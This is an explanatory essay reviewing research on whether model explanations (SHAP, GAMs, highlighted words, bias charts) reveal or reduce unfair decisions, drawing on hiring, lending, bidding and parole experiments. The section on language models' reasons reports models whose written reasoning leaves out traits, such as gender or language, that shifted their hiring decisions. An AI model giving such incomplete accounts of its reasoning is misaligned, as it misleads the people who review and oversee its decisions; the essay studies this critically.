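| Good grades, a strong essay and a poorer school | 40 | 90% |

The last rule admits a better-qualified class than the simple one, and more students from poorer schools. However, it uses the applicant's group, which may be lawful when the group is a type of school but often isn't when it is a race. Adding only the essay made the class better qualified but reduced the number of students from poorer schools. So the theorem doesn't imply that replacing a simple model with an opaque one will make decisions fairer.

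The theorem also doesn't apply to every readable model. Rudin's three rules treat people with similar ages and records alike, so they are simple in the theorem's sense. A generalized additive model (GAM) that uses all the available features doesn't group people this way.

### How explanations assign credit

Organisations that keep an opaque model often rely on feature attribution, which divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP does this with a rule from game theory. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant 50 points and one particular applicant 75. The expected score is 60 with only that person's income filled in, and 55 with only the postcode. If income is added first, it adds 10 points and the postcode then adds 15. If the postcode is added first, it adds 5 and income then adds 20. Averaging over both orders credits income with 15 points and the postcode with 10, which together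 account for the 25 points above average.

Feature importance measures how much a model's output depends on each input, but it is easily mistaken for a test of discrimination. *FairLint-DL* (2026) trained a model on census data about income and found that race had an importance of only 0.010. Yet the ratio between racial groups' selection rates was 0.564, far below 0.8, the warning threshold in American hiring guidelines. The paper attributes the gap to proxies, which are other inputs that correlate with race. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in income, which neither number can separate from unfairness.

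*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) compared two versions of a model. In one, sex received no credit for the predictions, but marital status and family relationship received more than in the other. The paper proposes dividing the difference in selection rates between groups among the features, instead of dividing up individual predictions. The credits then add up to the whole gap, so a reader can see how large it is even if it comes entirely through proxies.

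When inputs are correlated, the way credit is divided between them can also be arbitrary. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two closely correlated inputs that are about equally useful, such as postcode and income. Training starts from random numbers, and these can affect which input the model relies on more. One auditor may find that postcode is the third most important input and suspect discrimination, while another, who retrains the model on the same data, finds that it is eighth. The paper proves that, under these conditions, a single audit is no better than a coin flip at identifying which input matters more. With three such pairs, the chance of getting all of them right is one in eight. The paper proposes training many models and combining their attributions.

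Retraining matters a lot if a bank updates its model every few months, but less if the auditor wants to know only about the one model the bank uses. Caruana and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in GAMs, whose curves can change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An after-the-fact explanation can also be less accurate for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how closely four explanation methods matched two types of opaque model. They used data on income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The match differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% worse than the overall average. (The smaller figure is an average over pairs of groups, so one group can do much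 worse than it suggests.)

Errors in an explanation can hide a model's unfairness. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the simpler model used to explain it approves 55% of men and 50% of women. Someone who reads only the explanation sees a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gaps always equals the difference between the simpler model's average errors for the two groups, here −5 percentage points for men and +10 for women. Giving disadvantaged groups more weight when training the simpler model often helped, but it didn't remove the problem.

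*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications on the subject. It describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the explanations show debt counting more heavily against one of them. An audit of outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the model may be judging the two by different standards. It's also possible that the explanation is less accurate for one group, in which case the difference isn't in the model.

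The survey concludes that no method of explaining a model after the fact can certify that it reasons fairly. Certification would require the comparison used in counterfactual fairness, between the decision a person received and the one they would have received if their protected attribute had been different. A record of inputs and outputs can't supply that comparison without assumptions about causes. The experiments with LIME and SHAP also showed that people can make these explanations hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. An explanation from a company with something to hide is therefore poor evidence of fairness, though an honest developer can still use one to find errors.

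### The reasons that language models give

Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary sentences, but those reasons can leave out factors that changed the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search to find such factors. In hiring, five of seven models had an unstated preference for women. The search also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although nobody had told the search to look for this.

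The effects were small, at 3 to 5%, compared with the 6 to 12% that Karvonen and Marks found earlier using the same résumés. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, which seems to reduce bias. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographic traits most often, and the only hiring biases it left unmentioned concerned race. These mentions make its decisions easier to review, but a model can still be biased by a trait it mentions.

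Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that bias in the reasoning accounts for only 36% of the variation in the answers' bias. Prejudiced reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence that the decision was fair. Rerunning the model with a different name for the applicant is a better test, and so is editing the model's internal representation of race, as Karvonen and Marks did.

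### The same curves at an insurer and a hospital

Caruana remarked that the unedited pneumonia model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatics who get the usual care, and the model predicts that well, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to them without that care. The model's curves are the same for both uses, so a reader can't tell from them alone whether the model is safe to use.

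Someone reading a decision model can establish with certainty which inputs change its score, in which direction and by how much. This can uncover a penalty that nobody can justify, or rule out that the model uses race directly. But it isn't enough to tell whether a pattern comes from biology, treatment or prejudice, or how many people in each group it affects.

A model's size also limits what people can find by reading it. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. A doctor can check a list that short, but it would leave out a term that lowers the score of a small group of patients, as asthma did.

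## Whether understanding a model helps people decide fairly

The physician who helped edit the pneumonia model knew enough about asthma to distrust the model's curve. Most people who use a decision model see far less of it, perhaps a recommendation with a few highlighted facts. They may have only a minute to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help them correct unfair advice.

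Researchers have high expectations of what explainability can do for fairness. Arrieta and colleagues described it in 2020 as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness", a phrase that Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) quote in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sorted such claims into seven types in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. A workshop version of the survey, *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI*, covers 175 papers and finds a divide between the kinds of fairness researchers hope for and what explanations can do.

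Explaining a model may make people feel that it is fair, help them notice that it is unfair, or help them make fairer decisions when they use it. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, earlier experiments had mostly measured whether people felt the model was fair.

### Feeling that a model is fair

Explanations can make a decision seem fairer. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* describes a study of 267 people who considered a loan approval scenario. Explanations improved their view of how fairly the process informed applicants, and a chance to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either view.

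Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of several explanation styles by Dodge and colleagues as evidence that judgements of fairness depend on the style and on who is judging. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the model could produce about as much trust as real ones.

Schoeffer's own experiment shows that these feelings may depend little on what a model does. The researchers recruited 600 people online and asked them to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same model recommendations. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and a third saw highlighted words that tend to reveal gender, such as "husband" and "she". Both sets of highlights were genuine, because the team had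 trained two models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed.

On a scale from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair), people who saw the job-related words rated the model 3.53 on average, and those who saw the gendered words rated it 2.54. Both groups received the same advice, with the same mistakes, so the gap in ratings can't have come from a difference in how the advice treated men and women. People have a reason to dislike the use of gendered words, but a model that avoids them can make the same unequal errors, as this one did.

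### Noticing discrimination

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested whether people notice when a model openly discriminates. The model uses only race and gender, and predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

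In the experiment, 83 participants each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group learned little about the model except that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built it. Another group also saw its accuracy figures. For the third group, the researchers added charts of each candidate's grades and other traits, and short profiles of similar past candidates. This information was accurate but didn't show which facts the model used.

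People who saw all the information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw the least. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer people in the other groups did. Only three of the 83 people identified any part of what the model relied on. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the model's fairness across races were 3.9 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in both other groups. Ratings for gender, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups.

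The result is a warning about irrelevant detail. It doesn't show that people miss discrimination when an explanation reveals it, because no group saw the model's actual rule, which fits in one sentence and would presumably have drawn objections from most participants. But a company that wanted to make a biased model look respectable could copy the fullest version of this display without stating anything false.

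### When people overrule more, but no better

Schoeffer's experiment also measured participants' decisions. The model's advice was right in 8 of the 14 cases, and all 6 mistakes fitted a stereotype. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer, so they had a reason to look for the mistakes.

Explanations did not improve accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences are not significant. But explanations did change the gap in how participants labelled men and women. Without an explanation, participants labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 percentage points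 to 9.7, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

The gap narrowed because people who saw gendered words trusted the model less and overruled it more often, whether it was right or wrong. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. Overruling a model more often can reduce a gap without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose a model labels 200 women as teachers, but 100 of them are really professors. A user who overrules 40% of the labels at random leaves 60 professors mislabelled and wrongly relabels 40 teachers as professors. If the user overrules 50%, both numbers become 50. There are still 100 mistakes, but the share of women professors who are mislabelled falls from 60% to 50%.

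This may be a gain if calling a professor a teacher does more harm than the reverse, but it also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 10 of the 200 women were professors, overruling another 10% of the labels would correct one mistake and add 19. Participants' feelings about fairness didn't help them choose which labels to overrule. Those who rated the model least fair overruled 52% of its advice and those who rated it most fair overruled 31%, but the proportion of good overrides to bad ones was about the same in both groups.

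The task may have given explanations little chance to help. The researchers left out biographies that the models found easy, and some of the remaining ones may not have contained enough information for anybody to get them right. But other experiments have had similar results. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a review that found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations in most studies. They also list a 2021 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues among those in which explanations made it harder for people to follow a model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

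### Explanations that made bids less fair

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023), decisions became less fair even though an explanation showed that the model used race. The 459 participants acted as travel agents, bidding for one-night stays in New York for clients. Each host had a hidden asking price, and a bid below it failed. An agent whose bid succeeded earned a share of what the client saved, so the best strategy was to bid just above the asking price.

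Four of the five groups saw a model's prediction of that price for their first ten bids. Two of these groups saw predictions from a model with strong racial bias, and the other two saw predictions from a model that the researchers had trained to predict similar prices for Black and White hosts. For each model, one group also saw an explanation that coloured each fact about the listing red if it raised the prediction and blue if it lowered it. With the biased model, the colours consistently showed that the predicted price was lower because the host was Black.

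Wang and colleagues measured fairness as the average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to White hosts, as a share of the client's budget. For a pair of listings nearly identical except for the host's race, the median gap was zero without explanations and −3.6% with them, or about $7 on a $200 budget. Across all ten listings, it went from −1.1% to −2.3%. These figures combine the two models. They report no significant difference between the two groups that used the biased model, so the experiment is better evidence that explanations failed to help than that they do harm.

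The team also looked at how strongly the model influenced each bid:

influence = (bid − usual bid) / (prediction − usual bid)

The usual bid is the average from the group without a model. If that group bid $150 for a room and the model predicts $120, a bid of $135 means an influence of 0.5. With the biased model, predictions below the usual bid lowered bids more strongly for Black hosts than for White ones. Green and Chen called such differences "disparate interactions" in a 2019 study of risk assessments. They found that people can respond differently to the same kind of advice depending on whom it concerns, so even an unbiased model could lead to biased decisions. In Wang's experiment, explanations may have increased the difference between Black and White hosts, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.061).

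Wang and colleagues suggest that people followed a model that openly marked down Black hosts because the explanation made the bias look like a pattern in the data. In the real listings behind the experiment, White hosts charged $162 on average and Black hosts $135, even after the researchers matched the listings on size, reviews and neighbourhood. An agent who wanted to guess the asking price therefore had a financial reason to use race, and the blue colour confirmed that race was useful. Employers and lenders may have similar incentives when a proxy helps them predict who will quit or default.

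The participants resisted the model somewhat, since their bids were less biased than its predictions. They then made ten more bids without the model, and the groups no longer differed significantly in those bids.

### Choosing among equally good candidates

The largest of these experiments on racial bias gave people no explanations, so it shows what human reviewers do with biased advice alone. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

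Participants had to pick three people, so they usually chose two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of rounds in which they chose mostly White candidates. The "mostly" rows use preferences that the team measured in three real language models, or the reverse of those preferences.

| Candidates the model recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
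| Only White | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly White | 75% | 70% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly non-White | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White | 9% | 14% |

People showed no clear preference on their own, but they followed the model closely in either direction. In some conditions, even those who called its advice poor followed it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by researchers who ran the experiment, concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" such bias, and that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

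The evidence for "mitigate" is better than for "identify". Each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them balanced, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The candidates were also equally good, so following the model was a reasonable way to break a tie and did the employer no harm. People might resist the model more if it passed over a clearly better candidate. But real recruiters often choose among similar applicants too, and a small influence on every close decision can add up to a large disparity.

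Half of the participants took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before screening the résumés. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. For Asian candidates, the main change was that people chose them less often for low-status jobs. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training, but that seems premature given these results.

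### Showing people the model's bias

Perhaps people need to see how a model treats each group, not only which facts it uses. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers took the cases from the COMPAS data and changed them so that criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a model's advice, and 32 with advice and a chart showing how biased the model was and against whom.

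Daish and colleagues measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between black and white candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference. The average difference was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. They concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

The number of decisions could explain this result. Someone who judges four black and four white candidates can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a difference of 25 points, without any prejudice. Such chance differences tend to shrink as the number of candidates grows. For unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, as these participants were, chance alone would produce average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points with 4, 8 and 16 candidates per group. The reported differences are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation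 they ran beforehand showed no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests otherwise.

They also report that the accuracy of decisions to deny parole rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the chart. The 45% is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Half of the candidates had reoffended and people were right 60% of the time, so more than 55% of denials must have been correct. The 45% may be an average that counts people who never denied parole as 0% correct.

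The researchers arranged the advice so that it was right exactly half the time for every group, and they generated the charts at random, so participants couldn't have used either to find the model's mistakes. Daish and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the charts would have helped. A fairer test would give every group the same number of decisions and use a model whose bias is real. The study does show that such charts are hard to read. Even after an introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

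### Would professionals do better?

All five experiments on discrimination and decisions recruited members of the public online rather than testing people at work. Pi argues that simplified tasks can't show how explanations would help real users, and calls for tests with those users in their own jobs. A judge or recruiter knows the field, sees many more cases than the participants did, and may be held responsible for the result.

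Evidence on whether experience helps is limited. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found that people with hiring experience followed the biased model about as much as others did. But participants reported their own experience, and many had little. In the bar exam experiment, a law student argued in detail that the model was unfair because someone near the bottom of the class at a low-ranked school can still pass. The model didn't use school rankings. Because the display never showed the real model, the student had applied knowledge of the subject to a mistaken idea of how it worked.

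Critics could fairly object that several of the explanations were poorly designed. Highlighted words show what a model used, but a user who wants to correct its mistakes needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving users information about the model's fairness directly, and helping them work out what they know that the model doesn't. For example, a loan officer might know about an applicant's earlier job at a sister company. The experiment couldn't test the second suggestion because participants could know only what was in the biographies.

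Time and authority may matter as much as the explanation. Wilson's participants had under a minute per résumé, to match real screening. Nobody in these experiments had to justify a disagreement to a manager or risked blame for overruling a model that turned out to be right. Employees who face these pressures may disagree less often, so the experiments could overestimate how much human review corrects. The EU's AI Act will require overseers to have training and authority, but none of these experiments varied either.

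### Where explanations have helped

In some experiments, explanations have appeared to help. Lai and Tan (2019), cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, found that explanations greatly improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that such gains can come from people following an accurate model more often. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice in some situations. They argue that people choose whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. On this view, an explanation helps when it makes checking the advice easier than doing the task unaided.

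That fits the pneumonia model, where a doctor could compare the asthma curve with what doctors already know, which took far less work than examining thousands of patient records. It also fits research by Lebovitz and colleagues on AI in three areas of healthcare, which Schoeffer and colleagues cite for its emphasis on how professionals relate a model's output to their own knowledge. Participants who saw highlighted words in a biography had nothing comparable to check them against.

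Explanations have also narrowed a gap when the model's mistakes all ran in one direction and the display made people suspicious of the model, as the gendered words did. But a developer who knows the direction of the mistakes could then correct the model for everyone. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the résumé experiment, told the University of Washington that people have agency but that she didn't want to put all the responsibility on them. Wang's results support her view. The median gap between agents' bids to Black and White hosts was 0.4% of the budget when they used the less biased model and 8.2% when they used the biased one.
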